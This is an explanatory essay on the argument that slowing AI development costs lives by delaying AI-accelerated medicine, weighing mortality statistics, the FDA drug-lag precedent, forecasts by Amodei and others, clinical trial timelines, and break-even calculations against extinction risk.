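# The cost in lives of slowing AI, if advanced AI would speed up medicine

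## What is the argument that slowing AI costs lives?

Some opponents of slowing artificial intelligence (AI) argue that people would die because of the delay. They expect advanced AI to speed up medical research so much that treatments now decades away would arrive within years, and they count everyone who dies waiting for those treatments as a victim of the slowdown. The argument became common in 2023, after a public call to pause training of the most capable AI systems for six months. Some people who want AI to slow down agree that the delay would cause deaths but think slowing down is still worth it.

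Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all of it. A pause is a deliberate halt, of stated or open length, to building or deploying more capable AI. Pacing means slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without halting development. People who call for either are usually worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The cost of delay is the deaths and lost life-years that result when AI-made treatments arrive later than they could have.

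### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Around 170,000 people die every day, most of them from causes that good enough medicine could prevent.
2. Advanced AI would deliver that medicine much sooner than human researchers would without it.
3. Slowing AI by some length of time would delay the medicine by a similar length of time.
4. Some people would therefore die during the delay who would otherwise have lived.
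5. Deaths that a policy allows by holding back a treatment count against that policy.
6. So slowing AI has a cost in lives, and anyone who proposes it must say why that cost is worth paying.

Most of the argument is empirical. It depends on how many people die, what AI would do for medicine and how much a pause would delay medical progress, though some of these questions can't be settled in advance. The argument depends most on the acceleration premise, the forecast that advanced AI would compress decades of biomedical progress into a few years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who have made this forecast in print.

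The assumption that delaying AI would delay medicine by the same amount gets less attention than it deserves. It would be wrong if laboratories already had more promising drugs than hospitals could test, because another year of AI progress would then mostly add to the drugs waiting for trials. It would also be wrong if medical researchers could keep working with special-purpose systems that a pause did not restrict.

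The argument's only moral premise is its claim about what counts against a policy. Hardly anyone rejects the weak form of this claim, on which a health minister who withholds a working vaccine for a year has to justify the delay. The strong form, on which delaying a cure is as bad as killing, is much more contentious. The argument needs only the weak form, because it concludes that deaths caused by delay are a reason against slowing AI, not that AI should go as fast as possible.

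### How many people die, and of what

Statistics Times (2025) tabulates United Nations (UN) projections of 63.6 million deaths worldwide in 2026, or about 174,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page with regularly updated UN data, gives 63 million for 2025. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates 61 million for 2023, or about 167,000 a day.

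Writers on AI use rounder numbers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives 170,000 deaths a day, which fits the UN figure for 2024. In 2023 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote of approximately 150,000, which was right for about 2012. The difference of 20,000 deaths a day doesn't affect the logic of the argument, but it comes to more than seven million a year. The toll is also rising as the world's population grows and ages. The UN projections, which assume no medical revolution, put it above 185,000 a day in 2030 and 219,000 in 2040, so more people would die during each year of a delay if it came later.

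The seven largest causes account for nearly half of all deaths. The yearly figures below come from WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), and the daily figures are the yearly ones divided by the number of days in a year.

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 million | 26,000 |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 18,600 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | 9,900 |
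| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | 7,400 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 5,800 |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 5,500 |
| Cancers of the trachea, bronchus and lung | 1.8 million | 4,900 |

These are estimates, and the breakdown by cause is less certain than the rest. According to WHO, only about a third of the deaths in 2023 had a reported cause.

The list of leading causes of death partly supports the argument. Eight of the top ten worldwide are chronic diseases, and doctors can slow or manage most of these but seldom cure them, so better medicine could help a great deal. In low-income countries, however, seven of the ten leading causes are infectious, maternal, neonatal or nutritional conditions. Malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and diarrhoeal diseases are all among the ten, and effective treatments for these already exist. Many of the people who die of them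 die because treatment never reached them, and a faster supply of new drugs would not by itself change that. Deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62 percent between 2000 and 2023, but effective drug combinations had existed since the mid-1990s.

### An older case: slow drug approval

Economists had much the same argument about drug regulation half a century ago. In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended the automatic approval of applications that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not rejected within 180 days. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure the losses these changes had caused.

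Reason's *Trends* (1973), a news column in a libertarian magazine, summarized Peltzman's method. Peltzman built a model of drug development from pre-1962 data and checked that it reproduced the major changes of those years. For the years after 1962, it predicted more new drugs than companies brought out. Peltzman attributed the shortfall to the new rules, and cited evidence that they had added at least two years to drug development time.

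The missing drugs are an opportunity cost, which is the value of what people give up when they choose one course over another, not a bill they receive. The economist Casey Mulligan, in a 2023 paper quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, describes Peltzman's study as a comparison between the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market and the opportunity cost of effective drugs that never reached it. Peltzman found a net loss to consumers of $250 million to $500 million a year, or 5 to 10 percent of what they spent on drugs.

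That sum left out the rare disasters that stricter testing prevents and the rare great discoveries that it delays. Peltzman gave no annual figure for these but compared two typical cases. Delaying an innovation like streptomycin, an antibiotic that treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion. Preventing a disaster like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, through two more years of testing would be worth about $100 million. Peltzman judged that stricter testing was at least as likely to delay such an innovation as to prevent such a disaster.

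Milton Friedman discussed the study in a January 1973 *Newsweek* column and suggested that it might be better to abolish the FDA. In remarks reproduced on the economics website Econlib, he explained why a regulator would keep making this mistake. An official who approves another thalidomide loses their job, but one who rejects a drug that would have saved a great many people suffers nothing, because nobody will ever know who those people were. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point by asking, whenever a newly approved drug is announced as about to save lives, how many people died waiting for it.

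Beta blockers, which reduce the risk to people who have had a heart attack, were a favourite example of FDA critics. Europeans could get them in 1967 but Americans not until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours and ordered animal studies. Econlib reports that critics relied on an estimate of at least ten thousand lives lost to the delay each year. Dale Gieringer, whose work appears in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' judgments on the FDA, estimated that FDA delay in general led to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. Gieringer also estimated that the FDA's extra strictness, compared with foreign regulators, prevented some 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, including people who are harmed but survive.

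Delaying a drug can also prevent harm. Thalidomide was already widely used in Europe when it came before Frances Kelsey, an official at the FDA. Kelsey had seen reports of nerve damage and held up approval. She did not know about the birth defects when the delay began, but the link came to light before it ended. *New Rules for New Drugs*, a history of the 1962 law, credits the delay with averting a major catastrophe. Many advocates of an AI pause hope that it would likewise give people time to discover dangers.

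The drug case is good evidence that delay causes deaths, and it gives good reason to suspect that officials will undercount them. It is a weaker guide to whether slowing AI would cause more deaths than it prevents. Peltzman had years of data on drug development, and the disaster he considered was limited, with about a tenth of the loss caused by one important drug arriving late. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, and a disaster that killed everyone would be larger than any loss from delay that Peltzman or Gieringer considered.

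### The argument enters the AI debate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter whose signers asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Almost immediately, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, from three Washington think tanks, objected in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that a halt might delay or prevent advances in health care. They had learned at the Cleveland Clinic about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about work on treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

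They made a cautious version of the argument, about tools that already existed or were close. They took the letter to demand a general freeze on AI research and deployment, which is more than its signers had asked for. They also granted that many of the breakthroughs they had in mind would take years to develop and adopt in any case. If so, six months without a larger language model would probably have done little harm to the patients waiting for those breakthroughs.

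Josh Cason asked people on Twitter to think of someone with a terminal illness who believes that AI could speed up medicine enormously, and who "doesn't have til Christmas" to wait out a moratorium.

Piper replied to Cason in an essay, *The Costs of Caution*. She wanted AI to move a lot more slowly, but she thought the objection was important enough to lay out in full. She wrote that good enough medicine could in principle prevent almost all of the deaths that happen each day, and about five million of the people who die each year are children under five. Tens of thousands of scientists, engineers and policymakers work on problems like these, but every field has useful questions that nobody is studying because there aren't enough people.

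Her case for the acceleration premise starts from that shortage. She argued that once AI can do AI research as well as a human expert, AI that far exceeds human experts in every field may soon follow. It would be better at every part of medical research, from thinking of ideas and designing experiments to getting through bureaucracies. The computing power used to train such a system can afterwards run many copies of it. Piper cited an estimate that the computing power needed to train GPT-6, at the time two generations away, could carry out tens of millions of tasks in parallel, and she expected a higher number for superhuman AI. The world could then go from tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions, all better than the best humans. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there is a good chance of one within years of the arrival of AI that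 can do the research.

The last step is the weakest, because a thousand times more researchers wouldn't necessarily produce results a thousand times sooner. Patients would still have to enrol in trials, and factories would still have to make the drug. Piper's claim is compatible with these delays. If AGI came in 2035 and trials and manufacturing took five more years, a cure that arrived in 2040 instead of 2200 would still be 160 years early. She also thought that, just as electricity had done far more than make lamps cheap, AGI might change more than she had described, since she had imagined a world much like the present one except that talent was no longer scarce.

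Piper conceded all this but still wanted to slow down. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she wrote that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She weighed that against the risk of an irreversible catastrophe and found the risk too high. In a footnote, she wrote that her estimate of the danger assumed little progress in learning how to build such systems safely, and that she was optimistic if there was a lot more time. Her case for delay therefore depends on people using the time to make that progress.

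In the essay, Piper also criticized some of her fellow advocates of caution, who had asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She answered that this misdescribes what both camps believe. Anyone who fears that AI could overpower humanity already assumes it could do everything people can do and much more, and it would be strange if such an AI were useless against cancer.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He described medicine as being in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together, and listed car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix. He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder".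 The passage doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost or how soon. Calling these deaths murder also assumes that holding back a rescue is as bad as killing, which Andreessen asserts without defending.

Fortune (2023) responded sceptically the next day, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what about the lives that AI could end. The first question is less damaging than it looks, because if the great medical gains come from general systems, as Piper supposed, then slowing those systems slows medicine even if nobody intends it. Andreessen's two sentences do not answer the second question.

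Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on existential risk, does try to answer it. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive is on course to die within decades. On this view humanity has no safe option, and is more like a heart patient considering a dangerous operation than someone playing Russian roulette. Unlike Andreessen, Bostrom doesn't conclude that every delay is wrong. In his models the best choice is often to wait for a while, and how long depends on the numbers put into them.

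Piper and Andreessen could agree on what AI might do for medicine and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about how many deaths a delay would cause and what it would achieve. The deaths caused by a delay are those that happen because treatments came later, which is not the same as the number of people who die during a pause. A delay would lower the chance of catastrophe if researchers and governments used the time to make AI safer. A pause that didn't reduce the danger would cause deaths without preventing any, but one that reduced it enough could save more of the people now waiting for cures than it lost, because the catastrophe would kill them too.

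## How much faster could AI make medicine?

Forecasts that AI will transform medicine differ in what they predict, when their timelines start and how much they depend on faster clinical trials. Some predict that cures will reach hospitals within a decade, while others cover only how quickly researchers could find promising drugs.

### What the forecasters predict

The most detailed forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei on what could go right with AI. Amodei, who used to work in biology, guessed that AI would compress the biological and medical progress human scientists would make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. This period would begin once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times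 human speed.

Two years later, Amodei (2026) argued for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. This claim is bolder than the earlier one, though the time span is the same, because it predicts cures rather than an amount of progress and counts from September 2026, whether or not powerful AI has arrived. The two periods may still start close together, since in June 2026 Amodei judged in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if current trends held for another year or two.

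Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, has made looser claims. According to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*, he said in a television interview that there was a good chance of curing or preventing many diseases with AI, perhaps within a decade. "Many" is a weaker claim than "most major". Fortune (2026) reported that he believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient. Discovery is only the first stage, so even a gain that large might bring treatments to patients only a few years earlier. Hassabis and Amodei both run companies that benefit when investors believe such forecasts, which is a good reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

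The boldest claim is that superintelligence would end ageing, so that people would no longer become more likely to die as they got older. Amodei suggests, more modestly, that a compressed century might double the human lifespan to about 150, though he adds that biology may not allow it. He thinks people who lived that long might reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years to their lives faster than they use them up. His evidence is that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. None of this is strong evidence about people. As Amodei acknowledges, the twentieth-century gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, and slowing ageing would take different treatments.

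Even a century of ordinary medical progress probably wouldn't get people to 150. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. If death rates from all causes fell that fast for 50 to 100 years, they would be 64 to 87 percent lower at every age. But the risk of death in adults roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so 80-year-olds would then have the risk that people between about 57 and 68 have today, which would add roughly 12 to 23 years to life. Living to 150 would require treatments that slow or reverse ageing.

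### Ideas, experiments and tools

Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analyzing data. It would choose problems, design experiments, direct laboratory robots or human staff, and invent new methods. He thinks a few big discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that teach the body to recognize a virus. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives his headline figure of 50 to 100 years of progress.

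He offers several reasons to think talent is the scarce ingredient. The same people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many successful projects had little money or began as afterthoughts. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could edit genes.

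The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks. For much of that time biologists did not know what the bacterial system was for, and finding out took genome data and experiments as well as insight. A brilliant reader of the literature might have saved some of those years, but probably not all. Scientists who make several great discoveries also tend to have well-equipped laboratories, so their record doesn't reflect talent alone.

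Experiments are harder to speed up than ideas. Work on cells can take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and studies of people often take years. AI could choose better experiments, learn more from each and run many at once, but it can't make cells grow much faster. Amodei therefore doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The longer period matters because some experiments must wait for the results of others. With enough laboratories, scientists could run a thousand one-year experiments at the same time, but ten that each depend on the result of the last would still take ten years.

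Better tools could remove some of the waiting. DeepMind's AlphaFold system has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, work that Hassabis says would have taken a billion years of PhD students' time. Amodei hopes that new methods will let scientists learn from cells in a dish, or from simulations, what they now have to learn from live animals. AlphaFold is only partial evidence for this, because its developers could train it on a large public collection of protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. Nobody has a comparable collection of records showing how whole human bodies respond to new kinds of drugs over many years.

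### Trials and approval

Companies test most new drugs in people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a website that follows AI-designed drugs, gives these typical figures from the FDA:

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
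| 3 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Together, these rates mean that only 6 or 7 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time for a drug to get through the whole process at 7 to 8 years, at both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency.

Faster discovery alone would therefore make a limited difference. The review article *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years as the usual time from choosing a biological target to having a drug candidate. If that stage takes four years and the rest takes seven and a half, a new drug takes eleven and a half years. Making the first stage ten times faster would cut the total to just under eight years. Making it 1,000 times faster, as Hassabis hopes, would save only about another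 five months.

Better drugs would help more than faster discovery. If AI chose candidates so well that twice as many passed phase 2, and the same share of those passed phase 3, twice as many drugs would reach patients even if trials got no shorter. Trials of very effective drugs also need fewer patients. A common rule of thumb is that each group in a trial needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the spread of outcomes among patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 people in each group, while a strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei thinks trials today are slow in large part because many drugs barely work. He writes that the average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects.

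Even a very good drug would take time to test. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia ten years from now, researchers need either to wait ten years or to have an early sign that they trust. Rare harms are also hard to find in small trials. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is only about a one-in-four chance of seeing even one case among 3,000 people who take the drug.

Amodei warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" the approval system. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and existing patient data in place of some placebo patients. He also wants more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as tumour size, that stand in for outcomes like survival. These changes could save years, but regulators would first need evidence that the substitutes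 predict what happens to patients, and much of that evidence would have to come from trials.

Regulators can already approve some drugs faster. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept a surrogate endpoint for a serious disease before the company has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Under priority review, it aims to decide on an application in six months instead of the usual ten. Four months is a small part of 7 or 8 years, so faster review would matter much less than shorter trials.

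Amodei's forecasts depend on trials becoming much shorter. In his 2024 essay, he assumes that a very effective drug could get from start to finish in about a year. Researchers would then have time in 5 to 10 years to test a treatment, learn from the result and try again several times, rather than the one attempt they would get at 7 to 8 years per drug. The 2026 version also depends on shorter trials, since at today's pace a cure would have to enter trials by about 2029 to reach patients by 2036.

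### The Covid vaccines

The Covid vaccines are the best example of how fast the later steps can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and the first authorizations came that December. Testing and manufacture took nearly all the time in between. Amodei counts nine months to approval, though the December authorizations were for emergency use and full approval came later. He thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

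Intelligence alone probably could not have cut the testing to two months. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial had more than 43,000 participants. However well the vaccine was designed, the companies had to wait until enough participants caught Covid to compare it with a placebo. Their final analysis counted 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received the placebo. The companies could have enrolled more people, or researchers could have infected volunteers on purpose, but deliberate infection depends on what regulators and the public will accept.

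Conditions were also unusually favourable. The virus was spreading fast, the vaccines worked very well, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew the results. Chronic diseases develop over years, so a trial of a drug to prevent one would usually take much longer. Rollout took time too, and by the end of 2021 only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

One reply is that AI could speed up these later steps too. If 100 million extremely capable people had worked remotely on the vaccines, they could have planned how to use every suitable factory and truck, guided workers in real time and trained new ones. They might eventually have designed robots to do some of the physical work. AI might also find ways of checking drugs that are so reliable that regulators would drop some human trials, or patients would travel to countries where the drugs were already legal.

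The claim about manufacturing is fairly convincing, because organizing supplies and training workers are partly planning problems. But poor countries waited longer partly because rich ones had bought so many of the early doses, and better planning would not by itself have changed who got them. The claim that simulations could replace human trials is more doubtful. People come to trust a simulation when it correctly predicts the results of real trials, so the first AI-made drugs would probably still have to go through them. If the predictions were accurate, later drugs could move faster.

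Amodei also argues that medicines usually reach people once they exist, unlike some other technologies that work well but meet resistance. That is broadly true in rich countries but much less so in the poorest ones, as deaths from malaria and tuberculosis show.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the best test so far of AI's part in the process. Insilico used AI to pick the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's account of the work, reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target protein to a candidate ready for further testing. That is 1.5 to 3.5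 years faster than usual.

After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, 71 patients in China took part in a phase 2a trial. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres, so the result is promising. But each group had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

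The phase 3 trial began treating patients in September 2026. It will compare a year of treatment with a placebo in about 320 people at 47 centres in China, and its registry entry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well. This phase may therefore take about as much time as AI saved early in development.

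Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an existing drug that works in the same way. At week 16, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14 percent on Sotyktu. The FDA has given zasocitinib priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

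Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the target was already known. The company's head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval in 2027 would come about seven years later, close to the usual time. Sotyktu's history also suggests that uptake could be low. Its maker expected a blockbuster when the drug went on sale in 2022, but worldwide sales reached only $291 million in 2025.

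Other candidates are further behind or have failed. An antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines optimized with AI is now in two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people. Their main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug failed in an early trial. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in phase 1, but the advantage may not last in later trials. That would make sense, because phase 1 mainly tests safety. A safe, well-designed molecule will still fail in phase 2 if it acts on a protein that has little to do with the disease.

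Isomorphic Labs has been slower to reach patients than its leaders hoped. In July 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was preparing for its first human trials. Early in 2026, Hassabis hoped to begin them by the end of the year. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November 2026, it reported good laboratory results but was still moving its first drugs towards trials.

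None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, which is about AI that can do nearly everything biologists do. The drugs now in late trials came from older and much more specialized tools. But their record is relevant to how long trials take, the part of the forecast that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. AI has shortened the design of at least one drug by years, but the trials that follow still take about as long as before.

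### Three scenarios

The scenarios below cover most of the range between these forecasts. The numbers are rough assumptions, based where possible on the figures above. The lag is the time from finding a treatment to a clear fall in deaths.

| Scenario | What AI does | Lag | Effect on death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest speed-up | Doubles the pace of medical progress, while trials stay as slow as now | About 10 years | About a fifth lower than without AI, after ten years of faster progress and the lag |
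| Compressed century | Delivers 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | About 3 years | 64 to 87 percent lower than now at every age |
| An end to ageing | Keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy young adult | 1 to 3 years for treatments that reverse ageing, decades for those that only slow it in the young | At most about 1 death per 1,000 people a year |

In the modest scenario, death rates fall by 4 percent a year instead of 2. The scenario assumes a lag of seven or eight years for trials and approval, plus two or three for doctors to adopt the new treatments, so people who are seriously ill when the AI arrives would see little benefit. This scenario best fits the record of AI-designed drugs, although that record covers only a few drugs and early tools.

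The compressed century depends on discoveries getting through trials and approval in one year, as in Amodei's scenario, and then taking about two years to be manufactured and widely used. The full benefit would then arrive 8 to 13 years after powerful AI, and later in countries with weak health systems. If trials kept their present length, discoveries made just as quickly would take about 10 years to reduce deaths instead of 3.

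Ending ageing would reduce deaths the most. If it cut the death rate to one per 1,000 people a year, about 8 million people would die each year instead of more than 60 million. There is no good evidence yet on whether this is possible, or on how long even a superintelligence would need to work out how to do it. But a treatment that reversed ageing might be quick to test. About one in twenty 80-year-olds in rich countries dies within a year. If a trial gave 1,000 of them a drug that halved that risk and another 1,000 a placebo, about 25 people in the first group and 50 in the second would die within a year. A drug that only slowed ageing in 30-year-olds would take decades to show a similar difference, because few of them would die in that time even without it.

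## How many lives would a year of delay cost, and what must it buy?

To estimate how many deaths a one-year slowdown would cause, multiply three numbers:

*deaths caused by delay = deaths per year × share that the new medicine would prevent × years by which treatment comes late*

Demographers have good estimates of how many people die each year. *All countries*, a table of UN projections from France's national institute for demographic studies (INED), gives a world population of 8.30 billion in 2026 and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people, or about 64 million deaths. But if a pause delayed widely used cures from 2035 to 2036, the lives lost would be those of people who die in 2035, when the UN expects about 74 million deaths.

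The share of deaths that medicine would prevent is much less certain. These estimates assume 64 million deaths a year and that each year of delay makes treatments arrive a full year late. If AI only doubled the pace of medical progress for ten years, about 13 million lives would be lost for each year of delay. The figure would be 41 to 56 million in the compressed century, and about 56 million if AI ended ageing.

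A one-year delay would lead to about the same number of extra deaths whether the treatments arrive all at once or gradually. Suppose new drugs would prevent 10 million deaths in their first year, 20 million in their second and 30 million in every year after that. If the drugs arrived a year later, 10 million more people would die in each of the first three years, or 30 million in total. The total would also be 30 million if the drugs reached everyone at once and prevented 30 million deaths a year from the start.

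Slowing AI for a year would not necessarily delay treatments by a year. Halving the speed of AI progress for a year would set AI back by six months. A full one-year halt might delay medicine by less than a year if drugs were already waiting for trials, or by more if investors left and research teams broke up. If the halt delayed treatments by six months, the number of lives lost to the delay in the compressed century scenario would fall to between 20 and 28 million.

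### How much risk a year must remove

Delay can also save lives if people use the time to make AI less likely to kill everyone. The break-even risk reduction is how much a delay must lower the chance of extinction to prevent as many deaths as it causes. If a delay causes *D* deaths and *N* people are alive, the break-even reduction is *D*/*N*, because lowering the chance by that amount prevents *D* deaths on average.

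Suppose that medicine could prevent all of the world's yearly deaths, about 62 million, and that it comes a full year late. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion). A cut from 10 percent to 9 would be enough, but a cut to 9.5 would not. This threshold equals the world's yearly death rate, which is 0.77 percent in INED's figures for 2026.

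To break even, a year of delay actually has to reduce the risk by a little less than this, because some of the people whom faster medicine would save would then die in the catastrophe. The required reduction shrinks as the risk grows, from about 0.6 percentage points if the risk is 20 percent to about 0.4 if it is 50 percent.

Counting lives treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to the death of a child. This matters increasingly because the United Nations projects that over half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17 percent in 1995. Counting years of life instead gives a lower break-even if the new medicine is only moderately effective. Suppose it could prevent a third of deaths and give each person it saved another 10 years. A year's delay would then mean losing about 207 million years of life. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each of 8.2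 billion people, or 328 billion years. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 207 million divided by 328 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points, a twelfth of the earlier figure.

However long AI might let people live, the break-even can't rise above the yearly death rate, because longer lives increase the loss from extinction as well as the loss from delay. Suppose AI would give everyone 1,000 extra years. Each person who died waiting would lose 1,000 years, and the average person would lose 1,040 in an extinction. The length of life almost cancels out, and the break-even is 0.73 points. With 100 extra years, it would be 0.54.

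| What the medicine does | Years lost by each person who dies waiting | Years lost by each person in an extinction | Break-even for one year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents all deaths, counting lives only | Not counted | Not counted | 0.76 points |
| Prevents a third of deaths | 10 | 40 | 0.06 points |
| Gives everyone 100 more years | 100 | 140 | 0.54 points |
| Gives everyone 1,000 more years | 1,000 | 1,040 | 0.73 points |

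All these figures assume that treatment comes a full year late, and they would halve if it came six months late.

These figures are also averages over people with very different interests. An 80-year-old in a rich country who cared only about their own survival would want a year's delay to cut the risk from AI by about five percentage points, because that is roughly their chance of dying within the year. For Americans in their thirties, whose yearly death rate is about 0.25 percent, a cut of a quarter of a point would be enough. The same delay could therefore improve the chances of survival for most people alive but reduce them for the elderly.

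In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) asked whether preventing extinction was worth the money on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. He subtracted the world's average age, 38, from its life expectancy, 70.5, to get 32.5 years lost per person, or 247 billion years for the 7.6 billion people then alive. This is probably too low, because people who have already reached 38 can expect to live beyond 70.5. Even so, it makes one percentage point of extinction risk equal to an expected loss of about 2.5 billion years of life, the same as 62 million people each dying 40 years early.

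Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would lower it to 0.99 percent. On those assumptions, preventing extinction would cost an average of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much of what rich countries spend on health care, so even people who give no weight to future generations have good reason to prevent extinction. But Lewis's assumptions would not justify delaying AI for long if it could produce medicine that prevented most deaths. With a total risk of 1 percent, one year of delay would have to remove about three-quarters of the century's risk to achieve the required reduction of 0.76 percentage points.

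### Barnett's figures

Matthew Barnett, a writer who opposes an AI pause, says that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by even a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

A billion deaths is too high an estimate for a ten-year delay. UN projections imply about 685 million deaths from 2026 to 2035 and about 745 million in the ten years after 2030, including some young children who haven't been born yet. Even if AI could prevent every death, a ten-year delay would have to start well after 2030 to lead to a billion deaths, and by then many people alive today would already have died.

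In another exchange, Barnett used a better figure. He took an average of 68 million deaths a year, which gives 680 million over a decade, or about 8.3 percent of the world's population. He then supposed that AI had a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would spare each person a 1 percent chance of death from AI, on average, while exposing them to an 8.3 percent chance of death from ageing and disease. Barnett added that even a two-year pause that halved the risk would still raise people's overall chance of death. This follows from his assumptions, because two years of deaths come to about 1.6 percent of the population.

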